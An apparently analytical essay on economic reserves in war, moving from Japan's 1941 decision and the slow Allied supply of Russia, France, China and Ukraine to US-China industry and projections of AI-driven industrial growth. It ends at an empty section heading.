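Japanese staff officers in Europe concluded from the First World War that countries unable to supply themselves were lost, according to *Japan Prepares for Total War*. Japan needed foreign iron ore and oil, and conquest seemed the way to secure them. Its defence policy recommended fighting only one country at a time, as *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* notes. But by 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it imported most of its oil from the United States.

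On 25 July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States the next day, against the advice of the head of the American navy. The freeze, which Britain and the Dutch supported, cut off about 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The American government would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China.

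Japanese officials quickly estimated how long the country could last. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's Planning Board, expected collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that Nagano doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. The army, however, thought there was enough oil to fight.

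Other official studies compared the two sides' strength. Economists working for an army unit under Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru found the United States and Britain far stronger in a long war. In August the Planning Board's Total War Research Institute forecast how a war might develop. The institute studies that Morton describes called for invading the Dutch East Indies in November and attacking American and British territory in December. Also in August, young officials at the institute played the cabinet in an exercise and concluded that Japan would eventually lose.

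The American naval programme meant that Japan's position at sea would worsen if it waited. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70 per cent, adding some 1.3 million tons of warships. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet had about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength at the end of 1941, and expected this to fall to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. For the moment, according to Morton, Japan's navy was stronger than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined.

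The table shows how the balance in aircraft carriers changed. It leaves out the small, slow escort carriers.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large carriers, December 1941 | 6 | 7, of which 3 in the Pacific |
| Large carriers completed, 1942–44 | 7 | 14 |
| Large and light carriers at the Battle of the Philippine Sea, June 1944 | 9 | 15 |
| Aircraft aboard them | about 450 | about 900 |

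In the same three years the United States completed more than 250 destroyers and Japan about 50. The first of the new large American carriers, the *Essex*, entered service on the last day of 1942, about two and a half years after the navy ordered it. The new carriers first attacked in August 1943. By then Japan had lost four of its six original large carriers at Midway, in June 1942, to American carriers built before Pearl Harbor. Existing ships had stopped the Japanese advance, and the new fleet made it impossible for Japan to recover.

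Japan planned to seize south-east Asia quickly and then defend it until the Americans tired of fighting from island to island. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, did not think this plan would work. Two months before the attack, in a passage Record quotes, he warned that the war would last for years and exhaust Japan's resources, and that Japan should not start it with so little chance of success.

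### Months to win and months to arm

The three decisions share a comparison. Let W be the number of months an attacker needs to win, and A the number of months until American output counts at the front. Attacking looks worthwhile if

W < A

Once the United States has started to arm, each month an attacker waits takes about a month off the time it will have before American production reaches the war in strength. Waiting seldom shortens the time the attacker needs to win, and may lengthen it, since its other intended victims are arming as well. A slow but very large reserve therefore gives its opponent a reason to strike early.

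| | Time expected to win | Time expected before American forces counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, January 1917 | 5 months (navy) or up to 12 (Ludendorff) | About 12 months | Britain held out; large American armies fought from summer 1918 |
| Germany, 1940–41 | One summer campaign against the Soviet Union | Until 1942 or 1943 | The Soviet Union survived; American armies landed in France in June 1944 |
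| Japan, December 1941 | A few months to take south-east Asia; no date for American acceptance | Until about 1943 | Japan took the region by May 1942; new American carriers attacked from August 1943 |

Germany and Japan estimated quite well how long American industrial strength would take to arrive, and the United States was often slower than they feared. They were badly wrong about how long their opponents would keep fighting. A staff officer can count shipyards and steelworks and work out roughly when they will deliver, but their opponents' endurance depended on whether the British would ration bread, whether the Soviet government would collapse and whether Americans would accept the loss of the western Pacific. Japan took the territory it wanted on schedule, but this could not end the war without American consent.

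### Ideology, American will and undeclared war

A simpler explanation, that the attackers thought Americans would not fight, does not fit Germany in 1917 but fits Japan much better. Bethmann Hollweg (1916), the German Chancellor, recorded a view that America would break off relations but not declare war. By 31 January 1917, however, he was telling a Reichstag committee that he believed America would enter, according to Patterson's *Aftermath*. Japanese leaders expected Americans to fight but not to persist, and Record attributes this partly to a belief that Americans were soft and divided. The American government made a similar mistake about Japan. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, thought no rational Japanese could believe that attacking the United States would bring anything but disaster.

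The second rival explanation is that the United States was already taking part in the war, so open war would add little. This was largely true for Hitler in December 1941. Many Germans also believed it in 1917, but they were wrong, because only American entry kept the Allies supplied with credit and brought an American army to France.

Ideology best explains why the leaders saw no acceptable alternative to war. Hitler was convinced that Roosevelt, international capitalism and "world Jewry" were working together to destroy him, according to History News Network's *80 Years Ago, Hitler's Declaration of War Against the United States Sealed*. A ruler who believes this will treat American strength as a reason to hurry, because he does not think peace is possible. For Japan, Record gives as much weight to pride as to the threat of economic ruin. Withdrawing from China would have restored the oil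 supply and removed the need to race American shipyards, but the army would not consider it.

Japan's policymaking process also made it easier to avoid the hardest questions. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, describes policy papers that left disputed points undecided so that nobody would dissent. This helps explain how pessimistic estimates could circulate for months without changing the government's course. It explains less about the decision of 1 December, when Japan's leaders knew they were choosing war.

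The comparison of W and A therefore explains the timing of the attacks better than the aims behind them. It is most convincing for Japan, where officials wrote down how many months of oil they had and how fast their navy was falling behind. For Hitler, the comparison was one of several motives.

### Whether earlier rearmament would have helped

The United States tried to deter Japan with the forces it had. It moved its main fleet from California to Pearl Harbor in 1940 and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines in 1941. These forces may have made an attack on American territory more likely. Japanese planners considered taking Malaya first and bypassing the Philippines. The Japanese army hoped this would delay American entry into the war, but the navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could cut Japan's route to the south.

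A much larger fleet already in service might have deterred Japan. If Congress had voted the 1940 programme in 1937, many of the ships would have been ready by 1940 or 1941, and Japan would have faced something like the balance it expected in 1943 or 1944. Nagano was doubtful about war even when the balance most favoured Japan, so he would have had a strong case against it. Japan could have responded by attacking sooner, but in 1938 and 1939 its newest carriers were still under construction, and France and the Netherlands still controlled their Asian colonies.

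Germany would have been harder to deter. Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, argues that Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union rearmed on such a scale in the 1930s because they knew how strong Britain and the United States were. More American arms might have made Hitler hurry even more. In 1917 a bigger American army would have done little to change Ludendorff's calculation unless the United States also had the ships to carry it to France.

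Congress would probably not have paid for a huge fleet in 1937, when it was passing neutrality laws. By 1941 the shipbuilding programme was under way, but most of the ships were at least a year from completion. The oil embargo then forced Japan to decide whether to go to war while its navy was still near its greatest strength relative to the American fleet. If it waited, it would have run out of oil at about the time the new American carriers were ready.

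## Where outside supplies came too late or too slowly: Russia, France, China and Ukraine

Germany defeated France in 1940 before American production could make a difference. American supplies did little for Russia before its collapse in 1917, or for China before the Japanese offensive of 1944. Since 2022 the United States and Europe have struggled to make enough artillery shells for Ukraine. The supplying economies were large enough in all four cases, so the delays and shortages had other causes.

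### Russian orders in America, 1915–17

Russia went to war in 1914 with far too few rifles and shells for a long conflict. German and Austrian forces broke through its front in Galicia in May 1915 and had taken all of Russian Poland by the autumn. Some replacement soldiers arrived at the front unarmed and had to wait for the rifles of the dead and wounded.

In 1915 the Russian government ordered about 3.3 million of its army's standard rifles from two American firms, Remington and New England Westinghouse. Fewer than one in five had reached Russia by the revolution of March 1917. The firms had to equip factories for a rifle no American firm had made before, and Russian inspectors rejected many of the early ones. Winchester was much quicker, supplying nearly 300,000 lever-action rifles of a model it already made, altered to take Russian cartridges.

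Shells were late too. Early in 1915 the Canadian Car and Foundry Company, a maker of railway cars, took an $83 million order for five million shells. The company fell far behind schedule, and in January 1917 a fire, possibly set by German agents, destroyed its assembly plant in New Jersey.

Goods that reached Russia often got no further than the port. Ice closed Archangel for about half the year, and the railway south was narrow-gauge when the war began. Russia built a new line to the ice-free port of Murmansk but finished it only in November 1916. Vladivostok was open, but it was nearly 6,000 miles from the capital along a railway that was still single-track in places. By 1917 more than 600,000 tons of supplies lay there, much of it outdoors.

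Russia had tried to deal with this by ordering American locomotives. More than 800 heavy freight engines arrived, mostly in 1916 and 1917. Another 200 were still in the United States when the Bolsheviks took power, and American railways used them instead.

Faster deliveries probably would not have saved the Russian monarchy. Norman Stone argues in *The Eastern Front 1914–1917* (1975) that Russian industry had largely overcome the shell shortage by 1916. Russian factories made well over twice as many shells that year as in 1915, and in the summer the army won its greatest victory of the war, against Austria-Hungary. The revolution began with bread shortages in Petrograd, although Russia normally exported grain. Peasants were holding back their crops because money was losing its value and there was little to buy, and the railways could not move enough of what they did sell.

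American rifles could not have solved that problem. More locomotives in 1915 might have helped, though a railway also needs coal, repair shops and a government that can decide which trains go first. In the Second World War, nearly half of American aid to the Soviet Union crossed the Pacific, and the same Siberian railway, by then double-tracked, carried much of it. The Soviet government could also take grain from the peasants by force. The Russian failure in the First World War was therefore partly in transport and partly in administration, and more American output would have added to the supplies piled up at Vladivostok.

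### French aircraft orders, 1938–40

France had open ports, good railways and money to spend. In May 1938 it ordered 100 Curtiss Hawk fighters, an export version of an aircraft the American army already flew, and the first arrived that December. France then ordered more fighters, as well as trainers and two types of light bomber. The American army's air staff disliked selling its newest designs, and in January 1939 a new Douglas bomber crashed in California with a French officer aboard, causing a scandal in Congress.

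The arms embargo stopped deliveries for two months at the start of the war. In the spring of 1940 France and Britain together ordered about 4,600 more aircraft, most for delivery from that autumn onwards.

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its tanks reached the Channel ten days later, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. By then more than 500 American combat aircraft had reached France or French North Africa, though some were still in crates at Casablanca. The Curtiss Hawks made up about an eighth of France's single-seat fighters, and their pilots claimed nearly a third of the victories.

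More aircraft might not have changed much for France. Faris Kirkland argued in the *Air University Review* in 1985 that the French air force had plenty of aircraft but kept too few of them in front-line units, and that its fighters averaged less than one sortie a day. The air force also ended the campaign with a larger number of modern aircraft than it had at the beginning. The Germans made the decisive breakthrough on the ground, at Sedan, within the first four days.

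France could have ordered sooner, but the American aircraft industry was small in 1938, and even a much larger order would have had to wait for new factories, as the orders of 1940 did. The six-week campaign was shorter than the lead time of any modern weapon. An outside reserve can help only a country that can hold out with what it already has until the supplies arrive. Britain had the Channel and the Soviet Union had territory to give up, but France had a long frontier with Germany and its army was badly positioned.

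### The airlift to China, 1942–45

China held out for years but received very little from outside. It had been fighting Japan since 1937 and had lost its ports and most of its modern industry. Its main remaining supply route was the Burma Road, which ran through the mountains from the railhead at Lashio. After the Japanese army captured Lashio in April 1942, nearly all supplies had to be flown from India over the eastern Himalayas, on a route pilots called the Hump.

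| Month | Tons flown into China (approximate) |
|---|---|
| December 1942 | 1,000 |
| December 1943 | 13,000 |
| December 1944 | 32,000 |
| July 1945 | 71,000 |

The airlift carried about 650,000 tons in over three years and lost some 600 aircraft. The United States and Canada shipped almost as much to the Soviet Union in May 1944 alone. China's 3 per cent share of Lend-Lease overstates the help it got when it was in danger, because about two-thirds of that aid came in 1945. In 1943 and 1944 its share was around half of one per cent.

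In 1942 the United States lent China $500 million. Without a supply road, China had few imports to spend it on, and the loan did little to slow an inflation that was ruining soldiers and officials on fixed pay.

The small tonnage also had to be shared, and American air units in China took most of it. From the spring of 1944 these units included heavy bombers, which had to make several flights over the mountains to stock enough fuel and bombs for one raid on Japan. Most of the weapons for Chinese ground troops went to divisions fighting in or near Burma to reopen the land route. The armies in eastern China, which protected the American airfields, had received almost nothing.

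General Joseph Stilwell, the senior American officer in the theatre, had warned that Japan would attack the airfields if the bombing hurt it enough. In April 1944 Japan began its largest land offensive of the war, with about half a million men. It overran much of Henan province in weeks, took Changsha in June and Hengyang in August after a 47-day siege, and by November held the airfields around Guilin. Chinese casualties were probably half a million or more.

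It is hard to say how much better supply would have changed this. At Hengyang the defenders held out for nearly seven weeks with few guns, so even a modest amount of artillery and ammunition might have helped them considerably. In Henan the army had been taking grain from peasants during a famine, and some of those peasants attacked the retreating troops. American rifles would not have regained their support. But transport was the first constraint, because without a port or a road China could not have fielded a large modern army, however generous Congress was or however competent the Chinese government.

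China stayed in the war, but the offensive took the bases the airlift had been supplying and left the Nationalist government much weaker for the civil war that followed.

### Shells for Ukraine

Ukraine has had working railways, friendly neighbours and an army that can use what it gets. Its shortages since the Russian invasion of February 2022 are therefore a better test of how much its suppliers' factories can produce.

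The most important item for the first two years was the 155 mm artillery shell, the standard heavy round of Western armies. American factories made about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded. The United States has given Ukraine more than three million, which would have taken 18 years to make at that rate. Ukraine relied on existing stocks, as Britain had done with old American rifles in 1940, and on what the donors could find elsewhere.

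The table shows how far output has risen. The figures for 2023 and 2024, and all the European figures, come from officials and may refer to capacity rather than finished shells.

| | United States, per month | Europe, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,000 | about 300,000 |
| October 2023 | about 28,000 | – |
| January 2024 | – | about 1 million |
| Late 2024 | about 40,000 | – |
| Early 2026 | 36,000 | over 2 million |
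| Target | 100,000 by October 2025 | 2 million by the end of 2025 |

The American figure for 2026 comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). An Army representative confirmed that it was still correct in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. If the Army's earlier claim of 40,000 was right, output had stopped growing more than a year before.

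Europe says it has met its target. *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year* relays an interview in which the European Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, gave the figure in the table and said that air-defence missiles were now the more urgent shortage. Some caution is sensible, because in 2024 journalists working with Radio Free Europe reported that real European capacity was about a third of what officials were claiming.

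Even on the official figures, Russia makes more shells than the United States and the European Union combined. Kubilius told the European Parliament that Russia had produced four million shells in a year and the Union two million, according to Mail.ru's *Еврокомиссар по обороне*, which relays a Russian state news agency. American output of 36,000 a month brings the Western total to about 2.4 million a year. Yet the American and European economies together are more than twenty times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, and about eight times after allowing for lower Russian prices.

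Ukraine's worst months came in the winter of 2023–24. Congress held up new American aid for about half a year, and the European Union delivered only about half of the million shells it had promised by March 2024. Russian guns were firing several times as many rounds as Ukraine's, and Ukraine lost the town of Avdiivka in February.

The quickest relief for Ukraine came from buying shells rather than making them. In 2024 the Czech government began using other countries' money to buy shells wherever arms dealers could find them. The scheme delivered about 1.5 million in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025, and had contracts for about a million in 2026, according to Skai.gr's *Η Τσεχία εξασφάλισε για την Ουκρανία 1 εκατ. βλήματα πυροβολικού*. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Over 60% of Its Artillery Ammunition* (2026), the Czech president says the scheme provides over 60 per cent of the artillery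 ammunition Ukraine receives, although the number of countries paying for it has fallen from 18 to nine.

Ukraine also came to rely on small armed drones, which it could build itself in the millions and use in place of some artillery. Because of the shell shortage, it lost ground and lives and was less able to attack, but it did not collapse.

### Why shell production was slow to grow

A shell needs a forged steel body, an explosive filling, a fuze and a propellant charge, and different plants make each part. In July 2026, Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* listed the Inspector General's figures for the plants that make shell bodies.

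| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The Army spent $469 million on the Mesquite plant, which opened in 2024. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, adapted machinery designed for an older shell, and the Army accepted the risk because the machines were available. The machines never produced a shell body that met the specification. The current plan is for Mesquite to make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers to make another 9,000 by December 2028.

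Without Mesquite, the Inspector General expects the Army to reach 71,000 rounds a month. That figure is the sum of the other three targets, so it depends on Scranton more than doubling its output. The plants that fill the shells are further ahead. The Army opened a new one in Kansas in April 2026 (Chambers, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, 2026) and hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027 (Military Times, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*, 2026).

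Explosives and propellant are scarce as well. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports, largely from Poland. A new plant in Kentucky is due to open in 2028. European propellant makers get most of their cotton fibre, the raw material for nitrocellulose, from China.

Firms also hesitate to build plants that may stand idle after the war, much as American businessmen did in 1940. Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, asked for long-term contracts when he announced plans to go from 70,000 shells in 2022 to 1.5 million in 2030, according to *Rheinmetall zündet den Margen-Turbo*. In November 2026 he cut the planned capacity to between 1 and 1.1 million, mostly long-range rounds. MarketBeat's *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Revenue Target as Project Delays and Naval Cancellation Bite* explains that the company will therefore not need another powder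 plant. Rheinmetall also had about 80,000 rounds that it could not sell because a pilot batch was delayed.

Other contractors face similar delays. In November 2026, France ordered a plant to raise its output from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000, and expects the increase to take until 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). Another American supplier delivered 1.5 per cent of the new tank rounds it was due to hand over between 2021 and 2026, according to Peck's *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (2026).

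But none of these governments mobilized. None stopped car production to free steel and machinists, as Washington did in 1942. If a shell costs about $4,000, the American target of 1.2 million a year would cost less than 0.02 per cent of national output. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to what the forces need. The Ukrainian case is good evidence of what rich countries can do through ordinary peacetime purchasing, but weaker evidence of what they could do if they were in danger themselves.

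### American and Chinese industry

In 1937 the United States had nearly three times the war potential of the second-ranked country, but it no longer leads in the industries that mattered then.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing output, 2023 (%) | about 16 | about 29 |
| Crude steel, 2024 (million tons) | 80 | 1,005 |
| Share of merchant ship tonnage built, 2023 (%) | about 0.1 | about 51 |

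Chinese yards completed about 33 million gross tons of merchant ships in 2023, more than twice what American yards built in 1943. The American navy has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times that of the United States. The estimate mainly compares commercial yards and exaggerates the gap in warships, because American naval yards build few but very complex ships. It is the right comparison, however, for replacing lost cargo ships, and cargo ships were perhaps the most decisive American product of the Second World War.

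China also has more idle capacity than the United States. Its car factories could build far more than the 31 million vehicles they made in 2024. American industry has some spare capacity, but far less than its steelworks had in 1939.

In some ways China now resembles the neutral America of 1916. It is not fighting in Ukraine, but much of the industry that has adapted fastest to the war is Chinese. Its firms sell Russia machine tools and electronics, and both armies build drones from Chinese motors and batteries.

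### Can the United States repeat the 1940s?

Hacker, writing for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, concludes that the mobilization of 1940–44 is more useful as an aspiration than as a model. The United States then had the world's largest manufacturing base, public money for new plants, an economy reorganized for war and more than two and a half years to reach peak output. Few attacks reached American soil. Today a few specialized firms make complex weapons with parts from all over the world, and an enemy could hit American factories with missiles or cyberattacks.

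Hacker quotes Goldsmith's finding that each country's munitions output at full mobilization was roughly proportional to the size of its pre-war industrial workforce times that workforce's productivity. If this still held, a fully mobilized China would make nearly twice as many munitions as the United States. The rule may fit missiles less well than tanks, because one missing component can stop a production line even in a country that makes plenty of steel.

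The study overstates how large a defence budget a similar mobilization would require today. American defence spending rose fifteenfold from 1941 to 1945, and Hacker writes that a similar increase now would mean a budget of over $27 trillion. Fifteen times a budget of about $900 billion is about $13.5 trillion, half Hacker's figure. That would be about 45 per cent of national output, close to the share the country devoted to war in 1944.

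Michael Beckley is more optimistic about American power in *Unrivaled* (2018). He argues that gross output overstates China's strength, because a country with so many people and so many inefficient firms uses up much of what it makes. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but still lost to it in war. By his measure of net resources, the United States is still well ahead. His argument is a good reason to avoid judging power by steel output, but it is less reassuring about a long war of attrition, because China's shipyards and factories already exist and its government could redirect them without feeding its people any worse.

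Hacker also sees grounds for hope, because the United States still has a good deal of commercial industry that it could convert, and engineers could redesign some weapons so that ordinary factories can make them. Ukraine's drones support this, since a workshop can assemble one from commercial parts in hours. The Army, by contrast, could not convert a production line from one type of shell to another in three years. A country with few specialized arms plants might do better to choose weapons that suit the factories it has.

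An alliance is probably the best substitute for the American industry of 1940. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together account for about two-fifths of world manufacturing, well above China's share, and South Korean and Japanese yards build most of the ships that China does not. But those yards are within range of Chinese missiles. In a war in the western Pacific, the most useful reserve for the United States would be close to the fighting, unlike the American factories of the 1940s.

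## Whether people and ordinary factories could be a reserve in an automated economy

In the 1940s the United States could put unemployed people to work and convert ordinary factories to weapons production. Both would matter less in an economy where AI systems and robots did most of the production. How much less depends on how fast such an economy would grow, which can only be projected because no country has automated more than part of its industry. The people who estimated this growth were mostly not considering outside reserves, so any conclusions about reserves drawn from their estimates are largely inference.

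### Binder's estimate

One detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, at a competitive price. He argues that it could also operate robots, so industry could manufacture its own workers, which it cannot do today. An *industrial explosion* is the rapid growth that might follow once automated factories can build more automated factories.

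Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize.

1. He takes the American government's tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and adds the plant and equipment that each one uses and wears out.
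2. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which industry must also produce.
3. He assumes that industry reinvests all its output, and calculates the fastest rate at which every part of it can grow together.

Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if Binder allows for construction delays. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If an automated economy consumed half of its output, it would double every 20 months. None of this requires new technology beyond the AI. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference. If plants keep their present hours, however, his more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a doubling time of just over two years after such a rise.

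These rates apply to an economy already designed for growth. Today's economy makes too little machinery and metal, and multiplying its power stations takes years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition and uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives his results before accounting for construction delays.

| Years after full automation until energy output has grown | Plants keep present hours | Plants run round the clock |
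|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With realistic delays and saving, the first doubling takes four or five years even if plants never stop.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. The criticism is fair, since Binder assumes full automation from the start. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series suggested that the most advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the equipment required, but he had not looked into it in detail.

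### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar doubling time using a rougher method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to master office work before manual work, so people would still do the physical labour at first.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following AI instructions | A single rise of about tenfold |
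| Autonomous robot factories | Robots | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks |

For the second stage, they note that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their plant and equipment. If all those goods were new plant and equipment, their stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories better. They also expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

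The third stage is far more speculative. Its estimated speed is based on comparisons with living things, such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days.

### Wartime conversion as a model

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the build-out as a repeat of the conversion of car factories in the Second World War, but faster and with superhuman AI in charge.

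In the version where the United States and China race, both open special economic zones in 2028. People who have lost their jobs come for the high pay, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realize that they are obsolete except in a few niche industries.

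Daniel Kokotajlo explained the choice of car factories in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Robots and cars need similar parts and materials, so a rich AI company would probably buy car plants or partner with their owners. It would begin by paying millions of people, many of them unskilled. An AI would watch them through their phones and correct them as they worked.

The wartime record supports the idea of converting factories more than it supports the speed of conversion in *AI 2027*. Ford's Willow Run plant took about three years to reach its promised production rate, while in *AI 2027* new factories turn out new kinds of robot within about a year. Better management could have prevented some of Ford's delays, but the workers would still have needed new housing.

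Binder cites a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. The scenario's million robots a month is within that range, but it reaches that rate two years earlier.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Many economists expect nothing like this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks and treat them as *weak links*, so the tasks that improve slowest hold back the rest. If software is 2 per cent of national output, for example, unlimited free software would make a country only about 2 per cent richer, because people would still need everything else.

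Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their paper projects output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in a critical reply titled *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that their fastest scenario reaches growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

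Demand could be another limit. Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth but doubts that growth could stay at 30 per cent a year. His point about demand matters less in a war, when governments will buy almost any number of shells and drones.

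In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth of 30 per cent a year or more this century at about even.

The economists and Binder disagree partly about what to measure. The economists estimate the value of everything people buy, including child care and medicine. Binder counts physical output, and thinks his result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Physical output is the better measure for a war. But factories have weak links too, such as the machines that have kept the Army's Mesquite plant from making a single acceptable shell body. A table of 400 industries would not show such a problem.

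Robots are still far from replacing industrial workers. Binder wrote in August 2026 that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that he had failed to automate his own job. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but in May Binder put the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Davidson and Hadshar report that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, and that the world's total stock of robots had taken six years to double.

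Given these figures, anyone who predicts yearly doubling is relying on a model rather than a trend. The forecasts could still be right, since few firms would want millions of robots before AI can control them well.

### What a late start would cost

The speed of growth determines how long a large economy can afford to wait. Suppose a reserve has *k* times the output of its opponent but starts automated growth *d* years later, and that each economy doubles every *T* years once it has started. While the reserve waits, its opponent grows by a factor of 2^(d/T). When the reserve starts, its output as a multiple of its opponent's is therefore

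k × 2^(−d/T)

The ratio then stays the same because both sides grow at the same rate. The table uses *k* = 3, roughly the American advantage over Germany in war potential in 1937.

| Growth of both economies | Doubling time (years) | Ratio after a two-year delay | Delay that cancels the whole advantage (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 23.4 | 2.8 | 37 |
| 13 per cent a year | 5.7 | 2.3 | 9 |
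| 30 per cent a year | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Doubling every 20 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Doubling every year | 1 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

At ordinary growth rates, waiting two years hardly changes the balance between two economies, though an ally may be defeated in that time. If economies doubled every year, one three times as large as its rival would become the smaller of the two by waiting that long. Binder likewise writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

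The delay in the formula is a delay in automating, so a country that automated its industry in peacetime could stay out of a war for years without falling behind. A country that automated late might also grow faster than the formula predicts, by copying the leader's designs or buying robots from a third country.

The formula also exaggerates the damage in the early years, because neither economy would double every year from the start. In Binder's round-the-clock case, the leader's energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. At that point, a reserve that was three times as large but started two years late would still be producing 1.5 times as much energy as the leader. The two would be about level after five years, and the reserve's output would fall to about 0.7 of the leader's only later.

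This would reverse the incentives of 1917 and 1941, when Germany and Japan hurried to win before American output arrived. A small country that had automated first would grow stronger by waiting, and its larger rivals would have reason to act early.

### What people could do during the build-out

People and ordinary factories would be most valuable in those first years. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers as soon as full automation becomes possible. Prices of physical goods would rise, idle factories would restart, and more people might work in industry than before.

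The tenfold rise that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour has three parts. Ordinary workers would become about twice as productive, close to the best workers today. Better planning would bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best firms, about three times the average. People who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to about ten.

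That is probably too high. Some of the best firms lead because they have better machines or products, which workers elsewhere cannot get from instructions over a phone, and ten times the output would need far more steel and electricity. The manual workforce could double only in a country that has as many office workers as manual ones. The American mobilization of the 1940s raised total output by only about half. Even so, a threefold gain would equal more than a year and a half of growth in an economy that doubles every year. It would help a reserve catch up only if its opponent no longer relied on human labour, since otherwise both sides could make the same gain.

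Existing factories could help mainly by running longer. In Binder's model, working round the clock cuts the time to first double energy output from 4.3 years to 2.4. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for other uses saves a few months at most, because most are either still needed or, like houses, of little use to industry. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference.

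This seems to contradict the experience of 1942, when ending car production helped the American war effort. But Binder's model measures how quickly an economy can grow, and a country in danger mainly needs weapons. A car plant could make drones or armoured vehicles even though it cannot become a power station, so ordinary factories are likely to be more useful as a reserve for arms production than his figures suggest.

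People would also remain important if machines could not do every task. If one task in twenty still needed a person, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and Binder estimates that production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. With yearly doubling, that would take a little over four years. Output would then depend on population again, and a country with three times as many people could eventually produce three times as much, however late it had started. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If the economists are right about weak links, some of those tasks could go on needing people for decades, and a large population would keep much of its military value.

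### Why people might stop being a reserve

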